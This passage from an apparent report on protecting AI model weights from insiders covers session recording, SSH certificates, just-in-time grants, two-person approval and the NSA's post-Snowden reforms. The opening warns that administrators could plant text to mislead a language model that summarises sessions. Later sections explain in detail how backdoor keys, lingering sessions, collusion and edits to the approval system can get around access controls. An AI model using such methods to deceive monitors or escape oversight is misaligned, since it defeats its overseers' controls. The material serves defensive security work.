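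Some access products now use a language model to summarize each session. A model can review all 100 hours, but its summary can't include a file transfer the recorder missed. Administrators also control much of the text the model reads, so a dishonest one could print messages designed to mislead it.

To rely on these summaries, an operator needs to know their miss rate, meaning the share of sessions with real misuse that are summarized as harmless. An independent tester would have to measure it by planting misuse in realistic recordings, including attempts to fool the model, and counting the cases the summaries missed. A vendor's demonstration can't establish the rate. The test would need to be fairly large, because even if the model caught all 60 planted cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Without such a test, it is safer to use the summaries to choose sessions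 for a person to watch than to rule sessions out.

### Whether review detects or deters misuse

The evidence is thin, and much of it is old. In the 2005 sabotage study, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT found that people outside the security staff detected 71 percent of the incidents. Most came to light because data looked wrong or a system failed. Logs were much more useful afterwards, when they helped identify the culprit in 70 percent of cases; auditing procedures helped in 13 percent. These findings support keeping good records for investigations, but they are weaker support for using routine review to detect incidents.

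Theft of model weights would probably be harder to notice than sabotage, because a cluster runs just as well after someone has copied its files. Fraud may be a closer comparison, since the culprit wants everything to look normal. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a later CERT report, examined fraud in US financial services. Employers in its 80 cases took nearly three years on average to detect the crimes, according to Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector*.

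Gardner and colleagues draw on more than 3,000 incidents, but only ones in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so their collection can't be used to estimate how much misuse went unnoticed. They say stricter controls and monitoring of privileged users "might have detected" the methods insiders used to hide their actions. That caution is appropriate, because only six cases in a set of 50 thefts had clear information about those methods. In one of their examples, an administrator planted code that would have wiped data on more than 70 servers. It went undetected for over a year, until another administrator found it while investigating a system error.

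The best experimental evidence on deterrence comes from a hospital. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening patient records without permission. The hospital sent 219 of them a warning that night. During the seven-month trial, 2 percent of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40 percent of the rest. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

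The difference is very large, but it measures the effect of telling people they had been caught, not the effect of knowing that a recorder is running. The monitoring system also had an unusually clear rule to apply, because the employees were not treating the patients concerned. On a cluster, an administrator who opens a node that holds weights is often doing their job. A warning after the first offence also comes too late if that offence was copying the weights.

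More monitoring may not produce more deterrence either. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the more monitoring employees perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the rules. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions, not behaviour. We can learn little from these hospital findings about an administrator whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened.

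### What current standards require

Standards bodies tend to be firmer about logs than about session recordings. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026), which has covered AI systems since May, lists recording only as something an organization's controls "can include". The General Services Administration likewise lets each agency decide, based on its assessment of its risks, whether to record sessions and log keystrokes.

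The UK standard requires organizations to link command-line use to a named person and, wherever possible, log it to a central security monitoring system. They must keep the session logs of departing privileged users for at least 12 months. Shared accounts need an accountable owner and an expiry date, and their logs must trigger alerts for unusual or out-of-hours use. For AI systems, the standard specifically mentions access to modify training data or model weights, but not permission to read or copy them, which is enough to steal them.

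The Department for Work and Pensions also requires a person or software to monitor security-related operating system privileges within 15 minutes. That is far quicker than a weekly review of recordings, but a 250-gigabyte copy of a model could be transferred out in that time at about 2.2 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of a typical AI cluster's network.

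## From permanent SSH keys to short-lived certificates

An administrator with root on a node can add SSH keys to the node's list of accepted keys and use them later to bypass the vault and its session recorder. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues call these backdoor keys in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015), a report for the US standards agency NIST. They warn that organizations often don't audit the lists, so an added key can go unnoticed for years.

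### Keys that nobody can count

A static SSH key never expires, and its private half tends to spread because people copy it to a second laptop, backup software copies it again, and malware looks for it. Ylonen and colleagues report that many organizations don't know how many keys open their systems or who has copies, and that some large enterprises have hundreds of thousands or millions of keys for automated access.

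Heilman's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* quotes another paper by Ylonen, the inventor of SSH. That paper describes organizations with many times more obsolete keys than employees, and reports that in many of them about 10 percent of keys gave root or administrator access. Ylonen and Turner both worked for companies that sold key-management products, so these figures are best treated as rough indications.

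If each of a cluster's 768 nodes lists the permanent SSH keys of twelve administrators, there are 9,216 entries to maintain. When one administrator leaves, someone has to delete that person's key from all 768 nodes, and a node that is away for repair that day may come back with the old key still on its list. Some clusters keep everyone's home directory, including the key list, on shared storage. That makes removal easier, but a key that an intruder adds there will give access to every node.

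One overlooked SSH key can let intruders back in after a clean-up. In the conference talk *How Netflix Gives All Its Engineers SSH Access To Instances*, Lewis (2016) describes ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that thieves robbed three times in a month. After an insider stole funds, the company changed all its keys and rebuilt its systems with a new cloud provider, but thieves got in again. Lewis traces the later thefts to a single stolen SSH key and a backdoor. In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH logins to get into several European supercomputing centres, including the ARCHER service in Edinburgh, which went offline and replaced its users' passwords and keys.

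Ylonen and colleagues recommend moving the key lists to a place where only root can change them, recording an approval for every key, and regularly checking the lists against the approvals. This stops ordinary users from adding keys, but an administrator with root can still add one that goes undetected until the next check. SSH certificates can remove the need for lists of people's keys.

### The fields of a certificate

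An SSH certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given key may log in under given names until a given time. Each node stores the CA's public key to check the signature. The cluster above then needs 768 copies of one public key instead of 9,216 entries, and nobody has to change the nodes when an engineer joins or leaves.

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported certificates since 2010. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a certificate's fields. The table shows how an operator might fill them in for Lind, an engineer on repair duty for eight hours.

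| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | Lind's new key | Identifies the private key that Lind must use to log in |
| Serial number | 48213 | Lets the operator trace or revoke this certificate |
| Role | User | Separates people's certificates from servers' |
| Key ID | k.lind, laptop 0417 | Appears in the node's log |
| Principals | gpu-repair | Names that the node compares with the ones it accepts |
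| Valid after, valid before | 8 October 2026, 08:00 and 16:00 UTC | Sets the period in which Lind can log in |
| Critical options | source-address: 10.20.0.5 | Limits logins to connections from the gateway |
| Extensions | permit-pty | Allows an interactive terminal |
| Signature key, signature | The CA's public key and its signature | Shows which CA approved the certificate and exposes any change to it |

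The certificate also contains a random number of at least 16 bytes, an empty field for future use and a label for the type of key. The signature covers everything before it, so Lind can't change the expiry time or add a principal without making the certificate invalid.

Critical options restrict what a certificate's holder can do, while extensions mostly grant additional features. A server must reject a certificate with a critical option it doesn't recognize, because ignoring a restriction would give the holder too much access. It can safely ignore an unknown extension, since the holder then only loses a feature.

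Besides source-address, the draft defines the critical option force-command, which makes the server run one fixed command whatever the user asks for. A monitoring program could have a certificate that lets it run a GPU health check but not open a shell. A third option, verify-required, applies to hardware keys and requires the token to verify its user, for instance with a PIN.

The extensions in a certificate are worth checking before the CA goes into service. Sample certificates from Facebook and Netflix each have five, including agent forwarding and port forwarding. Lind's certificate has only the terminal extension, so nodes will not forward her SSH agent.

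### How the CA issues it and the node checks it

At 08:00 Lind runs the company's login tool, which creates a new key pair on her laptop. She signs in with her password and hardware key, as she would at an identity-aware proxy, and the tool sends the resulting token and the new public key to the CA. The private key stays on the laptop.

The CA verifies the token and looks up Lind's permissions. She is on the repair rota, so the CA fills in the principal "gpu-repair" and an eight-hour lifetime. Some companies also make the CA wait for a colleague's approval. The CA then signs the certificate, records it and sends it back. An eavesdropper who copies the certificate can't use it without the private key.

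When Lind connects to a node through the gateway, her laptop presents the certificate in place of a plain public key. The node checks that a CA it trusts signed the certificate, that it is a user certificate, that it is currently valid and that the connection comes from the permitted address. It also checks that the certificate lists a principal accepted for the account Lind requested and that the certificate is not on the node's revocation list. Finally, it checks the laptop's signature against the public key in the certificate, as in an ordinary SSH login.

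The node can do all this without contacting another machine. Facebook's 2016 account, *Scalable and secure access with SSH*, gives this as a main reason for choosing certificates. With a central login service, an outage can lock engineers out of the servers they need to repair. If a CA fails, nobody can get a new certificate, but anyone with a current one can still log in until it expires. Shorter lifetimes mean that a CA failure locks everyone out sooner.

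Certificates also help identify who is using a shared root account. If Lind logs in directly as root, the node's log still records her certificate's key ID and serial number. Facebook relied on this when it had engineers log in to production servers as root, and it sent the logs to a central system in real time.

### Host certificates

The laptop also has to verify that it has reached the right node. On a first connection, SSH normally shows a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the server's public key, and prompts the user to accept or reject it. The user should compare the fingerprint with a copy from another source, but many people just type "yes". Security engineers call this trust on first use. It works poorly on a cluster where engineers regularly reinstall nodes, because a reinstalled node may have a new key, which triggers a warning. Engineers who see many harmless warnings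 will probably ignore one caused by an attacker.

Host certificates replace this decision with a signature check. When the operator sets up node gpu-0412, a CA signs a certificate that contains the node's public key and lists the node's name as its principal. Administrators' laptops store the CA's public key and trust it only for names within the cluster. When Lind connects to gpu-0412, her laptop checks the signature and the name without prompting her. A reinstalled node gets a new certificate, and the laptops need no change.

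The operator's installation system has to confirm each new node's identity to the CA before the CA certifies it. The operator should also configure the laptops to refuse unknown host keys without asking the user. Miller allows an SSH client that can't verify a host certificate to treat the key inside it as a plain one, so the user could again be asked to accept a fingerprint. An attacker could then present an invalid certificate and hope that the user accepts it.

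### On the bastion or on the laptop

Facebook and Netflix published designs in 2016 that kept the private key for production servers off engineers' laptops. At Facebook, which had thousands of servers and engineers, an engineer first logged in to a bastion with two-factor authentication. A background process on the bastion fetched a certificate, which the engineer then used to log in to production. Facebook did not trust laptops with the keys because it could not control everything employees ran on them.

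Netflix also used a bastion, but with much shorter certificate lifetimes. Lewis explains that if the CA issues a new certificate for every connection, each one only has to last through the login. His sample certificate is valid for four minutes, compared with a week for Facebook's worked example, although Facebook suggests a lifetime such as 24 hours for companies with an automated CA. Netflix didn't want to slow its engineers down, so it let them connect freely and looked for suspicious sessions afterwards. It put details of each request in the certificate's key ID, including the engineer's name, address and command, so that they appeared in the node's own log.

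Like agent forwarding, keeping keys on the bastion exposes them to an intruder with root there. Four-minute certificates don't help much if the intruder can wait for the next engineer. Facebook's choice made sense if its bastions were harder to break into than its laptops, which was plausible when the alternative was a key file on a disk. Today an engineer can keep the key in a hardware token, where malware can't copy it, and reach the node with ProxyJump.

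Newer systems tend to issue the certificate to the user's own machine. OpenPubkey SSH, which Cloudflare open-sourced in 2025, does this without a separate CA. The user's machine creates a key pair and has the identity provider sign a token that commits to the public key. The software packs the token into the extensions field of an SSH certificate, so existing SSH programs can carry it. On the server, a small verification program checks the provider's signature, the expiry time and the public key, then looks for the user's email address on a list of permitted users. The default lifetime is 24 hours, according to Heilman.

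This leaves one fewer service to protect, since an ordinary SSH CA has to trust the identity provider anyway. But each server again needs a list of people, which someone has to keep up to date. The list contains email addresses instead of keys, so it is much easier to read. The standard setup also runs the verification program as root, so a serious flaw in it could expose the whole server.

Isambard-AI, a British national AI supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs, uses short-lived certificates, and limited-duration credentials were a requirement from the start. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) lists sponsored hackers and corporate espionage among the threats the machine should resist. According to StackHPC, a company that helps to build research clusters, the machine's operators built their own certificate authority, called Conch, and a login program called Clifton.

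*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a login in which a researcher signs in through their university and a web portal looks up their projects. Each researcher has a separate Linux account for every project, and the CA issues a certificate for those accounts only. Clifton can also set up ProxyJump. The certificates are valid for 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the user guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine.

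Isambard-AI doesn't follow the full procedure described above. Researchers may use an existing key pair instead of a new one, so someone who copied a key last year could still log in with it if they also had a current certificate or the researcher's university account. Users may also have to check server fingerprints by hand against the list in the guide.

This certificate system is for researchers. The roughly 20 administrators use separate accounts with hardware keys and connect through a private network and their own bastion. Alam and colleagues say that no administrator has root everywhere. Isambard-AI shows that certificates can work for the ordinary users of a large AI machine, but it is weaker evidence of how well they work for people with root.

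### Sessions that outlast the certificate

An SSH server normally checks a certificate's expiry time only at login. If Lind's certificate expires at 16:00 and she connects at 15:59, her session continues and can stay open for days. Lewis accepted this at Netflix, where a four-minute certificate was long enough because it only had to be valid at login.

BriCS deals with the problem partly through its rules. Programs such as tmux keep a command line running after the user disconnects. The centre forbids leaving these sessions open on the login nodes because they would bypass the 12-hour limit, and staff may end them without warning. The ban on bypassing the limit explicitly covers attempts by AI agents. The system itself closes a command line only after 24 hours without input, which is twice the life of a certificate.

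An operator can enforce the limit by having the gateway record when each certificate expires and close the connection at that time. In an emergency, someone has to cut off access sooner. Alam and colleagues describe a "kill switch" on Isambard-AI that lets people outside the team disconnect a particular user at the bastion or shut the bastion down completely.

A backdoor key that Lind added as root would still work after her certificate expired, so operators who introduce certificates need to turn off static keys as well. Root can turn static keys back on, so operators should also watch for their use. Netflix's server logs made this fairly easy, because only logins with a certificate produced a line with a key ID and the CA's fingerprint.

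### Revocation and the nodes that miss it

If a thief copies Lind's private key and eight-hour certificate at a random moment in her shift, the thief has on average four hours left to start a session. With a four-minute certificate, the average would be two minutes. Either certificate is a large improvement on a static key, but eight hours is still plenty of time to copy a model's weights.

Blocking Lind's account at the identity provider prevents new certificates, but the operator has to revoke the one already issued. Miller leaves the method of revocation to each SSH program and suggests a simple list of serial numbers that servers should refuse. Misframe's *signed ssh certificates* (2017), an engineer's account, describes a system modelled on Facebook's in which every server kept its own copy of the list and checked it without contacting anything else.

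A local revocation list works during a network failure, but it can be out of date. If an update takes ten minutes to reach all 768 nodes, revocation does nothing for four-minute certificates but is quite useful for eight-hour ones. Nodes that are switched off or away for repair miss the update, just as they miss the removal of a static key. The acceptance test for a repaired node is a good time to check that its list is current.

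Revoking certificates by serial number also requires each one to have a unique serial number. Facebook makes this point and advises companies to keep track of every certificate they issue. A company that can't revoke a stolen certificate has to replace the CA's key on every server, which Facebook calls the last resort. Lewis's sample certificate from Netflix has serial number 0, but this matters much less when a certificate expires within minutes.

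Automated accounts are harder to move to short lifetimes, and according to Ylonen they hold a large share of the keys. A repair program can't touch a hardware key every morning, and if it uses a stored password to request certificates, that password becomes the new permanent secret. Cloud providers can often avoid the stored password by confirming a program's identity from the machine it runs on. Programs also have to renew their certificates reliably. Expired login credentials were among the faults that interrupted Reflection's training run, so an operator who shortens lifetimes without testing renewal may cause more such failures.

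### One certificate for many accounts

A small mistake in the principals field can do the most damage. The certificate in Facebook's first example has the single principal "root", which, with the SSH server's default settings, gives root access to every server that trusts the CA. In an AI cluster set up this way, an engineer with a certificate for replacing network cards could log in to the storage servers that hold checkpoints.

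Facebook avoided this by using principals to represent groups of servers. Each server has a file listing the principals it accepts for each account. A web server's file for root might contain "zone-webservers", and a database server's "zone-databases". On Lind's cluster, the GPU nodes would accept "gpu-repair" for root, and the checkpoint servers would accept only "weights-storage", which the CA gives to far fewer people. Lind's certificate would fail on the checkpoint servers, although her root access on a GPU node would still let her read any weights in its memory.

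Facebook also had a principal called "root-everywhere" for people who needed access to all servers, because listing every zone in their certificates was hard to manage. Such a principal is both convenient and dangerous because it gives access to every server. An operator who needs one should issue it only in very short-lived certificates and raise an alert each time someone uses it.

Leaving the principals field empty can be worse than listing too many names. In 2024 HashiCorp fixed a flaw in Vault, its widely used credential store, which can also act as an SSH CA. If the operator had set neither a list of valid principals nor a default user, Vault could issue a certificate with no principals. HashiCorp warned that its holder might be able to log in as any user on the server. The risk depended on the server's configuration, because an empty list matches every account under some SSH settings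 and is rejected under others. Miller's draft calls for listing at least one name.

### Whoever controls the CA

Someone who steals the CA's private key can create a certificate for any person and any principal, and every node that trusts the CA will accept it. Only the CA's software enforces the eight-hour limit, so the thief can ignore it and even create certificates that never expire. An attacker without the key can do nearly as much by tricking the CA into signing a certificate, or by taking over an account that can change the CA's rules. The CA's administrators therefore have to count as people with access to the weights, even if they never log in to a node.

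The CA's signing key is usually kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs with the key but never releases it. This stops a thief from taking the key and using it later, but an intruder who controls the CA's software can keep getting signatures from the module until someone notices. Lewis describes a cloud version at Netflix, where Amazon's key-management service protected the key and the CA ran in a separate cloud account with the company's tightest controls. The CA didn't depend on any other Netflix system, so engineers could still use it to repair those systems when they failed.

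Splitting the CA limits what one theft can achieve. With separate keys for users and hosts, a thief who steals the host key can impersonate nodes but can't log in to them. An operator can also have the checkpoint servers trust a different user CA from the GPU nodes. Netflix deployed several trusted CAs and kept some offline for emergencies. If one is compromised, the operator can remove it from the nodes and continue with another. Each extra CA is one more key that a thief could steal, so having several works best when different servers trust different ones.

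Issuance logs can expose forged certificates. If the operator sends the CA's record of every certificate to a separate log server, a program there can compare it with the logins that nodes report. A login with serial number 51,000 is suspicious if the CA has issued only 48,213 certificates. A careful forger would copy a real serial number and key ID, so the program should also compare public keys. An intruder who controls the CA can also leave entries out of its log. If the hardware module keeps its own count, an operator who finds 412 signatures but 411 log entries knows that one certificate is missing from the log.

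Ylonen and colleagues objected to OpenSSH certificates for a related reason. With static keys, an auditor can inspect a server to see who can log in to it, but a server that uses certificates shows only which CA it trusts. In 2015, most organizations kept no systematic record of what their CAs had signed. They also said that no hardened CA product existed for OpenSSH.

Operators can now answer much of this objection. If no certificate lasts longer than eight hours, the last eight hours of a complete issuance log show everyone who can currently start a session. Most companies knew far less about who could use their static keys. However, the auditor has to trust that log, and certificates forged with a copied CA key don't appear in it. The copying may go undetected until someone uses a forged certificate on a node that reports the login.

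## Just-in-time grants and the second approver

Lind's eight-hour certificate gives her root on every GPU node for a whole shift, even if nothing breaks. With a narrower just-in-time grant, she requests privileged access when she needs it, gives a reason, and loses the access automatically when the time is up. Many companies add multi-party approval, which requires a second authorized person to agree before access is granted or an action goes ahead. The Department for Work and Pensions now requires just-in-time access instead of permanent administrative access wherever technically feasible.

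### One request, from ticket to expiry

Suppose the network card on node gpu-0412 keeps losing its connection, and the monitoring software opens a repair ticket. Lind asks the access system for the root role on that node for two hours, giving the ticket number and a one-sentence explanation.

Software first checks that Lind is eligible for the role, meaning the company has decided in advance that she may ask for it. It also checks that she is on the repair rota, that the ticket is open and lists gpu-0412, and that two hours is within the limit. The Department for Work and Pensions requires a check for "toxic combinations" of duties, such as creating payments and authorizing them. On a cluster, having both root on the GPU nodes and control of the log server would be such a combination.

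The policy then determines whether a person has to approve the request. If the scheduler has already drained gpu-0412 and the operator has withdrawn the node's permission to fetch weights, the risk is fairly low and the software can approve the request automatically. If a training job is still running there, the weights are in memory, so the system sends the request to a second engineer, Brandt. He signs in with his own hardware key and sees the request, the ticket and the state of the node.

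When Brandt agrees, the system creates a temporary binding, a record that links Lind to the role on that node until a set time. If the system relies on a clean-up program to delete the binding and that program crashes, Lind keeps her access indefinitely. It is safer for the node or cloud service to check the end time itself. The system also has to close any session she still has open when the binding ends.

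Finally, the system stores the request, the version of the policy it applied, Brandt's decision and the start and end times. A reviewer can compare this record with the session log. If the ticket concerns a network card but the kernel log shows a debugger attached to the training program, the reviewer should ask Lind why.

### Activated roles, temporary groups and certificates

The temporary binding can take several forms, which fail in different ways. A cloud directory, the service that holds a company's accounts and their roles, can make Lind eligible for a role without giving it to her. She activates the role for a few hours, and the directory deactivates it afterwards. Microsoft's Entra ID works this way. Role activation suits cloud accounts, where the provider's own services check the role, but it has no effect on a Linux node unless the operator connects the node to the directory. Some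 services read the role from a token that the directory issued earlier, and they may accept that token until it expires, even if the role has ended.

Temporary group membership works with older software. The operator gives a group the right to use sudo on a node, or binds the group to a role in Kubernetes. The access system then adds Lind to the group and later removes her, without changing the node. However, Linux sets a process's groups when the user logs in, so a shell that Lind opened during the grant keeps its membership after the system has removed her. Groups can also contain other groups, and an approver who sees only a group's name may not realize how much it allows.

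If the grant is a certificate, the CA signs it only after Brandt approves. Each node checks the expiry time at login, so no clean-up program has to run. To limit the grant to one machine, the operator needs a principal that only gpu-0412 accepts for root, instead of the general "gpu-repair". Ending the grant early requires revocation, which may not reach every node in time, whereas a directory can cancel a role in one place.

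Most AI clusters would need more than one of these methods, because a repair can require access to a node, Kubernetes and the cloud account. If each has its own request system, Lind may finish the repair with two grants expired and one still active.

### What 2.4 percent leaves out

The usual argument for just-in-time access is that it reduces the time in which a stolen account is dangerous. Take a team of 40 administrators with standing access. Their accounts hold privilege for

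40 × 24 × 365 = 350,400 account-hours a year.

If each administrator instead receives two grants a week of two hours each, the total is

40 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 8,320 account-hours,

or 2.4 percent of the original figure. Limiting the scope of each grant reduces exposure further. If standing access covered all 768 nodes and each grant covers one, the number of node-hours falls to about 0.003 percent.

These figures measure the reduction in risk only for an intruder who attacks at one random moment and then gives up. An intruder who has taken over Lind's laptop can wait for her next grant, which at two a week is usually only a few days away. Two hours is also plenty of time to copy the weights.

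An intruder on a gateway that decrypts everyone's sessions hardly has to wait for a live grant. The team's 80 weekly grants total 160 hours, and a week has 168, so on average about one administrator has live access at any moment, though in practice the grants would cluster in working hours and around failures.

An intruder who controls Lind's account can also request a grant. They can read the open tickets and submit a request that matches one, which will pass the software's checks. Requiring Lind to touch her hardware key for every request helps, though malware can time its request to coincide with one of hers.

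Impersonators may also contact the approver directly. The Department for Work and Pensions requires staff to validate administrative actions requested by phone, message or video call through a second channel that they can verify cryptographically. It considers recognizing a voice or face insufficient because of deepfakes. On a cluster, the access system could send the node's name and the requested duration to Lind's registered phone, which would sign her confirmation with its own key. This protects against someone pretending to be Lind, but not against Lind herself if she is dishonest, because she would confirm the request.

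### Approving a session, a command or the use of a key

The main protection that just-in-time systems add against a dishonest administrator is a second approver. How much the approver controls depends on what they are asked to approve.

In the weakest form, Brandt approves a session. He agrees that Lind may have root for two hours to repair a network card, but nothing limits her to that repair. Requiring his approval still stops an intruder who has only Lind's account, and it means a colleague knows she is on the node. Brandt could watch the whole session, but that would double the labour. The Department for Work and Pensions reserves constant side-by-side supervision for exceptional cases in which someone starts a vetted job before their security clearance is complete.

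Approving the exact command gives Brandt more control. Lind submits the command's full text and the name of the node, Brandt reads it, and the system runs exactly that text without giving Lind a shell. If the command runs a script, the approval has to cover the script's contents. Otherwise Lind could get approval for a harmless file and replace it before it runs. The system can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved script and refusing to run a file whose hash differs.

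This works well for known repairs but badly for diagnosis, where an engineer chooses each command after seeing the result of the last. If a diagnosis takes 30 commands and each approval takes one minute, Lind spends half an hour waiting. Safe proxies reduce the problem by offering a set of checked operations, so people don't have to judge every command from scratch.

The third option splits a secret key so that neither person can use it alone. The simplest method starts with the key *K* and a random number *A* of the same length. Brandt gets *A*, and Lind gets *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Together they can recover *K* by calculating *A* ⊕ *B*. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely.

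If Brandt is ill, however, nobody can use the key. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, solves this by hiding the key in a straight line. The operator chooses a prime number *p* and a random slope *a*, and gives person number *x* the value

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *p* = 97, *K* = 42 and *a* = 17, the first three people get 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at zero, which is 42. One person has a single point, and a line through that point could reach any value at zero. Real systems use much larger numbers, and a curve instead of a line if they require more than two people.

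The Department for Work and Pensions requires at least two privileged people to take part in any use of the most critical operating system privileges. It accepts a workflow that authorizes each activity, a "gatekeeper" who enables an operation and a separate "executor" who carries it out, or a system that needs several tokens or passphrase segments. Passphrase segments are weaker than proper key shares. If two people each know half of a random 16-character password, either has only eight characters left to guess. If the password uses letters and digits, that leaves about 218 trillion possibilities, few enough for a fast computer to try if it can test guesses offline.

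If Lind and Brandt combine their shares of a split key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the complete key. A hardware security module that requires two tokens avoids this, as do signing methods that combine partial signatures without assembling the key. Neither protects weights that a program has already decrypted. Key splitting therefore suits rare operations, such as changing the CA or opening an archive of old checkpoints, better than daily repair of nodes where the model is running.

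### How approval fails

The most common problem is probably that approvers get into the habit of accepting requests without reading them. If all 80 weekly requests in the example needed approval, the team would handle 4,160 a year. If one of them were malicious, an approver who accepted every request unread would still be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The General Services Administration classifies people who assign privileges without appropriate review as "complacent" insiders, separate from malicious ones.

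The best remedy is to send approvers fewer requests. If software approves repairs on drained nodes that can't reach the weights, approvers will pay more attention to the remaining requests. An operator can also plant false requests, such as one with a ticket for a different node, and measure how many the approvers catch. The ordinary approval rate is a poor substitute for this test, because a rate of 99 percent could mean that approvers are careless or that nearly all the requests are genuine.

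Two colluding administrators can defeat approval even if both read every request in full. Suppose two of the 40 administrators are dishonest. If requesters can choose their approver, the pair can approve each other's requests. If the system instead picks an approver at random from the other 39, each request has a 1 in 39 chance of reaching the accomplice, but after 27 attempts the chance that at least one has done so is about even. Random selection therefore works only if refused and withdrawn requests trigger an investigation. Requiring more approvers makes collusion harder but lengthens the wait for approval.

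An approver may also be honest and careful but unable to judge the request. A manager may not know whether attaching a debugger is a normal way to diagnose a stalled training run. Operators can show the approver the command, the node's current state and the data it can reach, and can require an approver who knows the system. That requirement makes collusion somewhat harder to prevent, because Lind's closest teammates are best able to judge her requests but also most likely to trust her or owe her a favour. For access to weights, a reasonable compromise is to require one approver from her team and one from outside it.

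An administrator of the approval system can bypass these checks by setting the number of required approvals to zero, adding a second account of their own to the list of approvers, or writing a binding directly into the database. The General Services Administration counts people who approve access as privileged users. The people who control the approval software need at least as much scrutiny, since they can replace every approver.

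Policy changes should therefore need approval from someone who doesn't administer the system, and the software should send its logs to a separate account. An independent program can look for bindings without a matching approved request. The Department for Work and Pensions also requires technical controls that stop lower-tier accounts from changing the credentials of higher-tier ones. In a stronger design, the node checks both Lind's and Brandt's signatures, using public keys that the approval system can't change. An administrator who edited the policy would then still need the second person's key, although root on the node could disable the check.

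### The cost of waiting

An engineer may have to wait for a colleague's approval while an idle cluster loses money. If a job on 6,144 GPUs stands idle for ten minutes during that wait, it wastes 1,024 GPU-hours. A wait that long would have roughly doubled the median time to resume after a failure in Reflection's main training run, but it would affect only the minority of failures that need a person to log in.

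Operators should measure this delay on their own clusters. The General Services Administration suggests a related metric, the time between a request for a new user and when that user can log in. For grants, the slowest requests matter more than the average, because one approver who is asleep at 3 a.m. can hold up a whole training run. If engineers expect such delays, they will ask for longer grants or request access early, and the 2.4 percent in the example will rise.

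### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii who had worked as a system administrator, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. In response, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators in the summer of 2013 and said the agency was cutting their number by about 90 percent.

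In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. Two years later the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven initiatives that concerned privileged access, visited four sites, and finished its report in August 2016. A redacted version became public in June 2017 after a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

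The auditors found that the NSA had effectively carried out two of the seven initiatives. It had introduced a tiered model of administration, and it had counted its system administrators and removed privileged access from people who didn't need it. It had partly completed two more, which were two-person access controls and stronger authentication for administrators. It had failed at the other three, which were to fully introduce technology to monitor privileged users, to reduce the number of privileged users, and to reduce the number of people authorized to move data on removable media.

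The Department of Defense Inspector General describes how the NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went wrong. The NSA did not know how many it had beforehand. Officials said they had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Between July and September 2013 the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them apply by email, with a justification, to get it back. The number of privileged users rose steadily once this re-enrolment began, although the NSA had recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013.

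The NSA handled data transfer in a similar way. Its list of people authorized to transfer data had become corrupted before the breach, so in early 2014 it made everyone reapply. It reported a reduction by comparing the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support. The number of approved people grew throughout the following year, so making people justify their access did not reduce it. The auditors recommended procedures to make approvers use consistent processes based on mission needs. The NSA agreed but did not specify what it would do.

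These findings leave the 90 percent cut uncertain. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of its system administrators, and Forensic Legibility's *Classified System Access Authority Failure Through Role-Exceeding Privilege Allocation at NSA* lists a 90 percent reduction as a completed reform. Because the public audit redacts the relevant counts, it can't confirm the figure. It also treats system administrators and privileged users as separate groups, so the number of administrators could have fallen while the number of people with privileged access rose.

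The audit's evidence on the two-person rule covers only physical access. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined who could enter data centers and machine rooms, and found that staff followed consistent processes to authorize entry. But the auditors also saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites and judged that the NSA did not supervise people and equipment inside closely enough. Approving a root session has the same weakness, because the approver decides who gets access but does not control what they do with it.

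The NSA's chief information officer replied that the agency had taken a "tactical and reactionary approach" because of the urgency after the breach. In its written response, the agency called the progress "a good news story" and argued that no plan could eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted that the risk could not be eliminated but said the agency should still have had a strategy and a way to measure completion.

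The problem with two-person access lasted well beyond the emergency. In July 2018, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2018) published its first unclassified report to Congress. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported the office's finding that the NSA had not properly implemented two-person controls for data centers and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later.

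The failure to put two-person access reliably into practice was still among the significant outstanding findings in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which covers the six months to March 2022. The report separately assessed identity and access management and found that the NSA had consistently implemented its policies in that area. The repeated finding on two-person access comes from inspections of many sites, so the same rooms may not have stayed unprotected throughout. Even so, nearly nine years after Snowden's disclosures, an agency with great resources and a strong motive had not reliably implemented the control.

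## Zero-touch production: automation in place of logins

A just-in-time grant still gives a person root on a machine, and the approver has little control over what that person does next. Google has tried to remove most of the reasons for logging in. *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes the company's rule for changes to production, the live systems that users depend on. Every change must be made by automation, validated by software beforehand, or made by an engineer through an audited break-glass mechanism, an emergency route around the normal checks.

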